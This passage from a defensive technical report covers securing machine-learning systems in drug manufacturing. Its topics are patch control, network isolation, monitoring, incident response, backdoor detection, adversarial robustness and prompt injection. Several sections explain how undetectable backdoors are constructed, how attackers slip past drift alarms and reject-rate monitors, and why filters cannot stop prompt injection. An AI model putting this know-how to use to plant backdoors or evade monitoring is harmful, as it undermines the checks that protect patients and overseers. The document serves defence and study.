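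Tiered access puts the first of these recommendations into practice. Most chemists can run the generator for approved kinds of project. A small group can change the properties it optimizes for, and a second person reviews each change. The system logs requests and checks its proposals against lists of controlled chemicals. This check catches only known substances, but a broader toxicity filter would block legitimate work because many cancer drugs are meant to kill cells.

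Developers of public models have used similar tiers, for commercial as well as safety reasons. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Google DeepMind released its code in November 2024 but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. Other non-commercial users could submit a limited number of jobs a day to a web server. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, let anyone download the weights, so they could not control access later. They instead trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

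A drug company cannot prevent misuse of generators that are already public, but it can control what its unpublished toxicity data would add to them. This is another reason to keep System B's weights and training data away from people who only need its predictions.

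## How to patch, monitor and recover a validated model

Signatures and access controls rely on the software that enforces them, and attackers keep finding flaws in that software. So a company has to keep changing a system like System A after validating it, even though any change could disturb the validated state.

### Patches and change control

The July 2025 drafts of the EU annexes, which were not final in December 2026, contain the conflicting aims of patching quickly and keeping systems validated. The European Commission's draft of Annex 11 says companies should install security patches as promptly as the vendor recommends, which for critical vulnerabilities may mean "immediately". It also says every change, including changes to the operating system, should follow a defined procedure, and that companies should requalify and revalidate the system if a significant change may affect product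 quality, patient safety or data integrity. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 adds that companies should assess whether each change requires retesting the model, even a change in the objects it inspects, such as vials from a new supplier.

Neither draft demands full revalidation after every patch, which narrows the conflict. The company has to assess the change and fully justify any decision not to retest the model. Much of the delay comes from starting that assessment afresh each time. Someone has to work out what the patch affects, write a test plan, find an approver and wait for a gap in production. If that takes six weeks, attackers have that long to exploit a flaw the vendor has already announced.

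If a company can't patch a system in time, the draft of Annex 11 recommends isolating it from computer networks and the internet where relevant. It recommends the same for platforms that the vendor no longer supports. This will affect many factories, because an inspection machine can easily outlast the vendor's support for its operating system. The draft therefore has companies finish validating their applications on a newer platform before support for the old one ends.

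System B does not have this conflict because it is a research tool outside GMP. An administrator can patch its server the same day and check the predictions afterwards.

### Separating the model from its platform

System A's developers can make patching much faster by keeping the model separate from the software it runs on. They put the weights, the rejection threshold and the code that prepares each image into one signed package, and leave the operating system, drivers and security software outside it. A patch to the operating system then leaves the package's hash unchanged, so the company can show that the model is the same and needs to test only whether it still behaves the same.

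A regression test runs the same inputs before and after a change and compares the results. System A's model is deterministic, so any difference after a patch needs an explanation. The regression set could contain 16,000 images of acceptable vials and all 4,000 defect images from the training data. Training images would be unsuitable for measuring accuracy, but they are acceptable here because the test only compares the system with itself. The final test set stays in reserve for new models.

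Replaying 20,000 images at the line's normal speed takes 67 minutes. If the patch changes no decisions on the 4,000 defect images, the company can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 0.075% of decisions on similar defects.

Some updates change the results slightly. A new mathematical library may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then move a score from just above the rejection threshold to just below it. The test should compare scores as well as decisions, and a person should look at every vial whose decision changed.

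Staff should also run known defective vials through the machine, because replayed images don't test the cameras, the lighting or the reject gate. They should measure how long each decision takes, because antivirus software that occasionally delays a decision by 200 milliseconds could cause the gate to remove the wrong vial, just as an attacker could by delaying the reject signal.

The company can agree in advance which tests each kind of change needs. The times in the table are illustrative targets.

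| Change to System A | Tests agreed in advance | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a password or tighten a firewall rule | Confirm that the cameras, gate and batch record still connect | 1 hour |
| Patch the operating system | Replay the regression set, measure timing, run known defective vials | 1 day |
| Update a driver or mathematical library | The same tests, plus a review of every changed score above an agreed tolerance | 3 days |
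| Change a camera, lamp or vial supplier | Photograph and test new vials, with results for each type of defect | 2 weeks |
| Change the rejection threshold | Run the final test set and compare error rates for each type of defect | 2 weeks |
| Install new weights | Repeat the full acceptance test, including irrelevant marks | 2 months |

The quality unit approves this table once, under change control, and then checks that staff followed it. A second, identical inspection computer makes the fast rows realistic. Engineers patch the spare while the line keeps running, test it, and swap the two between batches. If the patched computer fails, they can swap back within minutes, which also brings back the security flaw.

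Suppliers can undermine the arrangement by refusing to support a machine that the customer has patched. Under the draft of Annex 11, a contract with a service provider should cover how the provider releases new versions and whether the customer can test them first. The contract for System A should also set a deadline for the supplier to approve or reject each critical patch.

### What the FDA's guidance on software assurance adds

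FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives guidance on testing production software in medical device factories. The February text replaced a version issued in September 2025. The agency's drug centre was consulted on it, but it doesn't apply to medicines and is not binding even on device makers. A drug company can still borrow its method.

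Under that method, a company assesses each function of a system separately. A function has high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA's examples include software that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable, as System A's model does. A screen that charts the hourly reject count for later review would carry less risk, so the company could test a change to it without a written script for every step.

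The guidance also has companies consider failures that are "reasonably foreseeable (as opposed to likely)", such as a power cut. This standard suits security because a team can foresee an attack before it can estimate how likely it is.

In one of the worked examples, a manufacturer uses project management software that the vendor hosts and updates automatically. The vendor supplies a summary of the changes and its own test results, and the manufacturer assesses how the changes affect its intended use and tests accordingly. The manufacturer also writes an automated test of the software's access controls and keeps it to check future changes. The FDA also recommends keeping system logs as evidence instead of screenshots and paper, which would let System A's regression test produce most of its own record.

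The FDA generally leaves general-purpose networking, user authentication and backup software outside its validation requirement, but the draft of the EU's Annex 11 requires companies to control changes to a GMP system's platform, whatever their risk. A company that supplies both markets should follow the stricter European approach, and can use the FDA's reasoning to justify lighter tests. Neither text explains how to test a learned component against an attack.

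### System A's place on the factory network

How urgently a system needs a patch depends on where it sits on the network, because an intruder has to reach a flaw to exploit it. Under draft Annex 11, companies should divide their networks into segments, allow only necessary traffic through the firewalls between them, and review the firewall rules periodically, because people open connections and forget to close them.

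The most relevant advice on AI is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure in general. The agencies prefer designs in which the factory pushes data out and no outside system has a standing connection into it. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through a monitored holding area.

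In System A, the inspection computer would send images through a one-way link to the archive on the research network. An intruder on that network could read or corrupt the archived copies but could not send commands back to the inspection computer. The link would also make an unpatched inspection computer much harder to attack, though an inspector might not accept that a computer with an outgoing link is isolated.

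An engineer can place patches and new models on a transfer server in a zone between the two networks, where software checks their signatures and scans them. The inspection computer then collects them during a planned stop. The supplier's engineers connect through the same zone, on request. Staff may be tempted to use USB sticks instead, but under the draft of Annex 11, companies should disable the USB ports on critical computers unless a device needed to run the system uses them.

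CISA and its partners also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Nobody can approve 300 decisions a minute, so System A needs points at which people step in. The line could stop automatically if the reject rate leaves its normal range, if the model's file changes or if the model passes a vial known to be defective.

The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual work. An inspector who spends five seconds on each vial checks 720 an hour, so matching System A's full speed would take 25 inspectors. With five trained inspectors, the line could run at a fifth of its normal speed. The company has to decide in advance whether that would keep patients supplied, or whether it also needs an older rule-based inspection machine.

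The agencies also warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on automation. A company could have its inspectors examine a sample of vials every week, which would keep them in practice and provide an independent check on the model.

### What lost production cost Merck

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware reached the American drug maker Merck through an accounting program called M.E.Doc and spread freely between the company's computers. It infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all, according to the court opinion summarised in PropertyCasualty360's *Merck cyberattack damages don't fall within policy exclusion for 'hostile/warlike action'* (2023). No security team can respond at that speed, so barriers between networks have to be in place beforehand.

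The attack disrupted manufacturing, research and sales worldwide. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, estimates about $260 million in lost sales that year. Manufacturing and clean-up expenses came to $285 million after insurers paid about $45 million. Merck expected to lose another $200 million of sales in 2018 because of backlogged orders. The lost sales and expenses total $745 million.

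The shutdown also contributed to a shortage of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Demand had been higher than expected, and Merck borrowed doses from a US government stockpile of children's vaccines. Merck (2017) estimated that the borrowing reduced third-quarter sales by about $240 million. Merck later replaced some of the doses, which brought the reduction for the whole year down to $125 million.

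Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that a policy exclusion for warlike acts applied. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. The attack involved no machine learning, and none of these figures gives the cost of stopping a single production line, but they do show that lost production can cost about as much as the repairs. Merck's outside manufacturers were unaffected, which is a reason to keep some production capacity that doesn't depend on the same network.

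### What to monitor, and what drift alarms miss

Segmentation will not stop every intruder, so the company also has to watch the model in use. For System A, it should monitor the inputs, the outputs and the system itself.

Input monitoring tracks properties of the images, such as brightness, sharpness and the position of the vial. Drift is a change in these properties over time, for instance as a lamp ages. Draft Annex 22 calls for metrics to detect drift and for regular monitoring of the model's performance. Output monitoring tracks the reject rate, the model's confidence scores and the time each decision takes.

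The company needs a record of the approved state to detect unauthorised changes. Software can compare the hashes of the model package, settings and programs with that record every hour and send the result to a separate computer. The draft of Annex 11 requires someone to review the audit trail before a batch is released, unless the company can justify a later review. This review should reveal an engineer's change to the rejection threshold, but it may miss an intruder's direct edit to the settings file, because the draft only requires the audit trail to record manual actions by users.

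Performance is hard to monitor because staff can recheck the vials that System A rejects, but the ones it wrongly accepts leave with the good ones. Many companies would therefore rely on the reject rate as a warning sign.

Suppose System A inspects 18,000 vials an hour and normally rejects 2% of them, or 360 on average. If rejections are independent, the standard deviation is √(18,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 19. A common alarm setting is three standard deviations from the average, so the alarm would sound below about 304 rejects an hour or above about 416.

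If an attacker made the model accept all vials with fine cracks, which normally account for 1% of rejects, the hourly reject count would fall by 3.6. That is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and no one looking at the chart would notice. Even if the company added up the counts, the missing rejects would take about 245 hours of production to amount to three standard deviations. By then the line would have passed about 880 cracked vials.

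That estimate is generous, because it assumes the true defect rate never changes. If a better delivery of glass lowered the reject rate from 2% to 1.9%, rejects would fall by 18 an hour, five times the effect of the attack.

Counting each type of defect separately works much better. At an average of 3.6 fine-crack rejects an hour, the chance of seeing none for two hours is e^−7.2, or less than one in 1,000. An alarm triggered by two hours without a fine-crack reject would therefore detect complete suppression quickly and rarely sound by mistake. If an attacker hid only half the cracks, the drop in the count would take about ten hours to reach three standard deviations. This method requires the model to report the type of defect, so the developers must decide to use it before labelling the training images. The counts also come from the model that may have been compromised, and an attacker's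 well-designed replacement could label other defects as fine cracks to keep the count up.

More sophisticated drift detectors have a similar weakness. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most of them treat drift as independent of the model in use, whereas an attacker chooses changes based on how the model behaves. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that data can drift in ways that commonly used detectors miss. Drift alarms are still useful for detecting failing lamps and dirty lenses, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nobody has attacked the system.

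Attackers can also exploit the response to drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how poisoned data can misdirect a model's adaptation to a real change, or cancel it. System A's weights are frozen, so this can't happen while it runs, but it could if a drift alarm led the company to retrain hurriedly on recent images from the line.

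### Known defective vials and second inspections

The company can learn so little from the reject rate that it needs tests with known answers or a separate check of the vials. The table shows the case where the attack hides every fine crack.

| Check | Time to detect the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total reject rate | About 245 hours | Ordinary changes in quality hide the effect |
| Count of fine-crack rejects | 2 hours | Relies on the model's own reports |
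| Ten vials with fine cracks, run every hour | Up to 1 hour | Covers only the defects in the set |
| Second model on every image | About 17 minutes on average | Sees the same images as the first |
| Leak test on 200 accepted vials an hour | 73 hours for a 95% chance | Slow, and limited to defects that leak |

Running the known defective vials every hour, as well as before each batch, reduces the number of vials in doubt. In an eight-hour batch, a model swapped just after the first check could inspect almost 144,000 vials before the next check, compared with about 18,000 if checks are hourly.

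A test vial that the model accepts may reach a patient, so each one needs an identifying code, and staff must account for all of them before the line restarts. The code must be invisible to the inspection cameras, or a corrupted model could learn to reject coded vials and accept other cracked ones. The company also has to replace test vials that wear or break.

A second model, trained by a different team on separately labelled images, can examine every vial at little extra cost. A vial with a fine crack arrives about every 17 minutes, and the first one would make the two models disagree. If they also disagreed about 0.1% of sound vials, one person could review the resulting 18 false alarms an hour. The second model should run on its own computer under different accounts. A second model would not help against an intruder who replaced the images before they reached either model.

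A leak test doesn't use images, so it can expose that attack. But only about one accepted vial in 4,900 would have a hidden fine crack, so the company would have to test about 14,700 for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing every vial would solve the problem but requires a machine that can keep up with the line.

Hourly test vials and separate counts for each defect are the sensible combination for most companies, and they need little new equipment. The next addition is a second model. If a missed crack could cause serious infection, as with an injected sterile medicine, a leak test on every vial may be worth the price.

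### Responding to an incident

When one of these checks fails, staff have to act before they know whether they face an attack or a fault, so the company should write the procedure in advance and name who makes each decision. Zhang and colleagues assign incident response to a dedicated engineer who also handles security testing and monitoring. A drug company also needs to involve its quality unit, because security staff can isolate a computer but can't decide whether a medicine is fit to sell.

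1. Isolate the system. The shift leader stops the line or switches to the fallback, and disconnects the inspection computer from the network without turning it off. The shift leader needs authority to do this without asking a manager, since every minute of delay adds 300 doubtful vials.
2. Preserve the evidence. A specialist copies the computer's memory, which disappears when the power goes off, then the disk, the weights, the settings and the logs. The specialist records a hash of each copy. Staff also put aside the vials from the end of the run.
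3. Restore a signed version. Engineers rebuild the whole computer from a clean backup, since replacing the weights alone would leave any other malicious software in place. They close the route the intruder used, then run the regression set and the known defective vials before restarting.
4. Identify the affected batches. Investigators look for the last moment at which independent evidence showed that the system was sound.
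5. Decide what to do with each batch. The quality unit can release it, have it inspected again or reject it, and must consider a recall if it has already shipped.
6. Notify those who need to know, including medicines regulators, cyber security authorities, the machine's supplier and any customers who received affected product.
7. Retrain if the model itself was at fault, using only verified data.

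Restoring from backup works only if the attacker couldn't reach the backup. Under the draft of Annex 11, companies should keep backups physically apart from the original and on a different logical network, and test that they can restore them. For System A, a useful test starts with an empty computer and ends with the line passing its checks, to show how many hours recovery takes. If the fault entered during training, the signed version also contains it and earlier versions may too, so the line has to stay on its fallback.

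The number of batches in doubt depends on how often the company checked the model's weights. Suppose a computer checks them only at start-up, and staff find them altered 24 hours after it last started. The line has inspected 432,000 vials since then, or three eight-hour batches, and all of them are in doubt. With a trustworthy hourly check, only 18,000 would be. Testing the system with a set of known defective vials can also narrow the period, but only for the types of defect in the set. If the intruder could have falsified the checks, investigators have to go back to the earliest sign of the intrusion.

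If the stored images are reliable, the company can run the approved model on them. At line speed, one computer would take 24 hours to process 432,000 images, and ten could finish in under two and a half. The company would then know how many defective vials got through, but it could locate them only if the system had tracked each vial to its package. Without that record, staff have to inspect whole batches again. One inspector checking 720 vials an hour needs 200 hours for a batch of 144,000. Staff also have to inspect the vials again if the intruder replaced the images.

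Batches that have left the factory are the hardest to decide on. The quality unit has to weigh the harm from the suspected defect against the harm from withdrawing the medicine, which could be greater if patients have no alternative. It also needs distribution records to find the product. In one of the FDA's examples, software that prompts staff to consider a recall carries high process risk because a missed prompt could compromise safety. An attack like NotPetya could disable that software when the company needs it, so the company should keep a recent copy of the distribution records offline.

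Notification deadlines vary by country, product and the data involved. The incident plan should list the authorities, contacts and deadlines for every market, and the company's lawyers should keep it current. Suppliers should have matching duties. Under draft Annex 11, a contract with a service provider should set out how the two sides communicate about quality and security problems.

Retraining is often unnecessary. If someone swapped the weights or changed the threshold, the approved model was not at fault. If the training data was corrupted, the company goes back to the last verifiable signed dataset, corrects it and trains a new model, which needs the full acceptance test. Images that the line captured during the incident should stay out of the training archive until people have relabelled them by inspecting the vials themselves. Otherwise, the corrupted model's mistakes could become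 the next model's training labels.

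## Where the principle is hard to apply to learned components

A retrained model goes back to System A's line once it passes the acceptance test. A thorough test is good evidence that the design of a mechanical part, such as the reject gate, meets its requirements. It is weaker evidence for a learned component, because nobody can write down everything the component should do, or read its weights to find out what it will do. Signing the model, restricting access to it and patching its platform do not solve either problem.

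### What testing can prove

The reject gate has a complete specification. When a reject signal arrives, the gate must remove that vial within a set time, and an engineer can check its program for every case. "Reject cracked vials" is not a complete specification, because nobody can define a crack in terms of pixels. The 200,000 labelled images are used in place of a definition, but they cover only the vials that someone photographed.

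The company therefore has to test the model on examples. If the model rejects all of 3,000 randomly chosen defective vials, the company can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than about one in 1,000 defective vials, by the same calculation as for the 299 marked vials. This holds as long as the defects in production remain similar.

That bound doesn't apply to vials that an attacker chooses. An attacker needs only one marked vial to trigger the marked-cap backdoor. Suppose the mark also occurs by accident on one vial in a million. A random sample of 3,000 vials would then have a 0.3% chance of including a marked vial, and the company would need to sample about three million for a 95% chance.

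*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem at a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan model. The bank can easily check the model's average accuracy, but random checks miss bad behaviour on rare inputs.

Testing every input is impossible. Suppose each of System A's images has a million grey pixels, and an attacker can leave each pixel unchanged or make it one level lighter or darker. One image then has 3^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with more than 477,000 digits.

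Some weaknesses arise without an attacker. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up a multi-year programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran on backdoors. They found that models without a planted backdoor often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts like a planted backdoor. If most of System A's cracked training vials came from a shift with a bright lamp, the model might partly learn to recognise the lamp.

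A team can still specify parts of the behaviour, even though it can't define a crack. For example, it can require the decision to stay the same when a vial turns by 90 degrees, the cap changes colour or the lamp dims by a tenth. Testing these rules needs few new labels, because the team can photograph the same defective vials under each condition, but it will find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for.

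Like learned models, human inspectors have no complete specification, and companies qualify them by having them inspect vials whose condition is already known. Comparing models to inspectors is fair for ordinary mistakes but less so for attacks, because every copy of a model makes exactly the same mistakes, which two inspectors rarely do. Someone who steals the model's weights can also search for those mistakes in private.

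### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In ordinary software, a reviewer could find the line of code for a backdoor that accepts any vial with a marked cap. A model's weights contain no such line. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in a much stronger sense, and gave two kinds of construction for them.

In the first, the attacker adds a hidden check to a finished model. The check tests whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount, form a valid digital signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof relies on the assumption that nobody can forge the signatures, which the company also assumes when it signs its own model files.

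The second kind works even against a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, the defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

The second kind of proof covers only simple models, namely those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer, and not the deep networks that usually inspect images. The first kind requires an attacker who can alter the finished model before the company uses it, and the second requires one who runs the training. In both cases the attacker must later be able to make precise changes to an input. In System A, camera noise would probably scramble a signature hidden in the faintest details of a vial, so the attacker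 would have to alter the image after capture, which cameras that sign their images would prevent.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrowed the threat further for attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can install a secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of triggered inputs can recover the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it and the attack fails.

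Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, but when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The result applies to working out the trigger rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which a company usually gets only after an attack.

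In System A, a dishonest labeller who only changes labels cannot plant a cryptographically hidden backdoor, but the supplier of the starting model might be able to, because the supplier controls the random numbers and the weights. The company should therefore put more effort into establishing where the starting model came from than into scanning it.

### How far detection gets

The teams in IARPA's programme settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that would change the model's answers. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

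Detectors that score well in such tests can do poorly when backdoors are less reliable. In one round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. Reese and colleagues then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, less reliable backdoors made little difference to detection. Less reliable backdoors should worry a manufacturer, because an attacker who can mark many vials does not need the backdoor to work on each one.

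Detectors can also mistake an unusual training method for an attack. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than usual. After the researchers rescaled the measurements, the test flagged no clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. But for one of the three model families in the study, the threshold was based on a single clean model. A drug company with one model from one supplier would have even less to compare it with, unless the company trained several clean models by the same method.

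For language models, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and tests whether any act as a trigger. When the backdoor produced a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, by the same calculation as for the vials.

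The scanner works less well when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It had tested the scanner only on language models, so the scanner offers no assurance about System A or System B.

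### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are impossible to find, a company might still be able to make them harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see.

Their method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The answers are 87 and 85 (because −15 becomes 85). The user then asks for 87 + 85 and gets 72, the correct answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

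The trick works because addition has a known structure that ties the answer to one question to the answers to others. A backdoor causes errors on particular inputs, so the 2024 method picks related inputs that each look randomly drawn when seen on their own. The backdoor will then rarely affect the answers. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain other simple functions. Nobody knows a similar rule for deciding whether a vial is cracked from photographs of other vials, so System A cannot yet use the method.

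Controlling the random numbers is more practical. If the company chooses them itself, records them and reruns the training, it can detect an attacker who tampered only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that such checks suit a supplier who only provides computing power. They are much harder to apply when the supplier also contributes expertise, as the maker of an inspection machine does. Briefly training the model further on clean data cannot replace these checks, because the signature-based backdoors can be built to survive it.

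### Adversarial examples and certified robustness

Evasion needs no backdoor, because it also works on models trained without tampering. The attacker alters an input to create what is called an adversarial example. Duddu and colleagues write it as *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original input and *δ* is the change, which the attacker calculates to make the model's error as large as possible.

Small changes to an input can add up to a large effect. A simple model might multiply each of a million pixels by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and add the results. Random changes of one brightness level per pixel mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about 1. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the total moves by 1,000. Deep networks are more complicated, but similarly sensitive.

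In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial inputs during training and add them to the training data with the correct labels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes this as the most successful practical defence. However, a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

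Results are still modest. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. The models correctly classified 27% to 64% of the attacked images and 82% to 94% of the unaltered ones. On unaltered images, they were substantially less accurate than ordinary models, even those of the same design.

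Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, *p*₁ the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and *p*₂ the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than the certified radius *R* can alter the result, where

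*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The software estimates the shares from a sample and uses cautious values, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. With only two answers, accept and reject, the formula becomes *R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). If *σ* is 0.5 and the model labels 99% of the noisy copies of a cracked vial "reject", then *R* = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

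The radius measures the total change to the image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, about 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or about a quarter of a level in each of a million pixels.

The table shows the share of images from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, that models classified correctly with a guarantee. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares an existing method that uses one noise level for every image with a new one that picks the level for each image.

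| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | Sun and colleagues, one noise level (*σ* = 0.5) | Sun and colleagues, noise level chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 17.0% |

In the 2025 paper, both methods classified about 74% of unaltered images correctly. Stronger noise extends the radius but hides detail. In the 2019 experiments, raising *σ* from 0.25 to 1.0 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. System A chooses between two answers rather than 1,000, so its accuracy could be much higher, but noise would hide fine cracks first.

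Smoothing is also slow. Using 10,000 noisy copies per image on a single graphics processor, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to certify one small photograph by the standard method and 23 seconds by their own. System A has 0.2 seconds, which is too short to certify images during operation. The company could still certify its test images during validation, which would take about 12 hours for 3,000 images at 14 seconds each.

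Smoothing also does not protect against backdoors. It relies on the model being right about most inputs close to the one in question, and whoever trained the model may have corrupted its outputs for all of them, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

### Evasion with a real vial

In these experiments, the attacker could adjust every pixel. On a filling line, only an intruder between the camera and the model could do that, and such an intruder could more easily replace the image of a cracked vial with one of an intact vial. Robust training would not help against that replacement. Signed, time-stamped images stop both attacks, so the company should pay for those first.

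An attacker without network access would have to change the vial itself, in a way that works at any rotation, through curved glass and under the line's lamps. Anyone able to handle the vials before inspection could also contaminate the product directly, so evading inspection this way makes most sense for a glass supplier that wants to hide poor quality, for example with a coating that makes cracks harder to see.

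A certified radius would give little assurance in that case. A 10-by-10-pixel mark that changes each pixel by 100 levels makes a total change of 3.9. At a radius of 3.0, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images. Tests with real marks, smears and coatings are more informative, and they also cover accidental droplets and reflections.

Instrument signals are an easier target. A model that monitors a bioreactor may read only a few dozen numbers, and an intruder who controls a temperature sensor can send any value, so a guarantee that covers only small changes doesn't help. But a tank holding 2,000 litres can't warm by five degrees in one second, and another sensor on a separate connection should agree with the first. Ordinary software can enforce both rules before the data reaches the model.

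System B differs from the other systems because changing a compound's structure gives a different compound. A contractor paid to propose safe molecules could search for ones that System B wrongly rates as low risk. Laboratory tests would later expose these molecules, but with some loss of time and money.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Language-model assistants remain vulnerable to prompt injection despite robust training. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an analysis by NCSC technical director David C published in December 2025, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

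A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and the document it should process as one stream of text, and it predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the risk of prompt injection by marking which part is the document or by training the model to give instructions priority. David C argues that these measures try to impose a distinction the technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

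Filters have the same limit, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a blocked sentence. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who submits 300 documents has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. In its analysis, the NCSC advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker promises to stop prompt injection.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues link the wider danger to giving a model too much freedom to act and accepting its output without enough checking. Both are design decisions that a company can make differently.

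David C's main advice is to limit the assistant's actions through ordinary software that the model cannot override. One simple rule is that an assistant reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. While it reads a supplier's certificate, for instance, it should be unable to release a batch, open another supplier's files or send an email. The company should also log the assistant's inputs, outputs and actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the refused actions may give an early warning.

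These limits reduce the damage an attack can do, but they don't ensure that the assistant's answer is correct. Suppose the assistant can only fill in a form with a batch number, a date and a purity between 0% and 100%. A hidden instruction can't make it send an email, but could still make it enter 99.8% when the certificate gives 94.1%. A separate program could read the number from a structured file, or the company could test the material. If neither is possible and a wrong value could harm a patient, then, as David C concludes, a language model may not be suitable for the task. The draft Annex 22 would also exclude language models from critical manufacturing uses, though for other reasons.

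### Removing data from a trained model

If System B's partner withdraws its 10,000 compounds, the company can retrain the model from scratch without them or try machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on them.

Of these, only full retraining is certain to remove the data, and only if the company starts from a model that was never trained on the data and repeats any choice that depended on it, such as the boundaries between risk bands. The computing should be affordable for a model of System B's size. For System A, most of the cost comes from repeating the acceptance test. For a large language model, the training alone may be too expensive.

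A company can plan ahead to reduce the amount of retraining it may need later. It could divide System B's 50,000 compounds into ten groups of 5,000, train a separate model on each group and average their predictions. If the partner's compounds fill two of the groups, the company can switch off those two models and keep the other eight. If it had mixed the compounds at random, all ten models would need retraining. Dividing the data reduces accuracy, since each model learns from only a tenth of it.

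Approximate unlearning changes the weights directly. One method continues training so that the model becomes less confident about the withdrawn compounds, while also training on the remaining ones to preserve accuracy elsewhere. This may take a small fraction of the time needed for full retraining, but there is usually no guarantee that the information is gone. It may remain in the weights even if it no longer appears in the model's usual answers.

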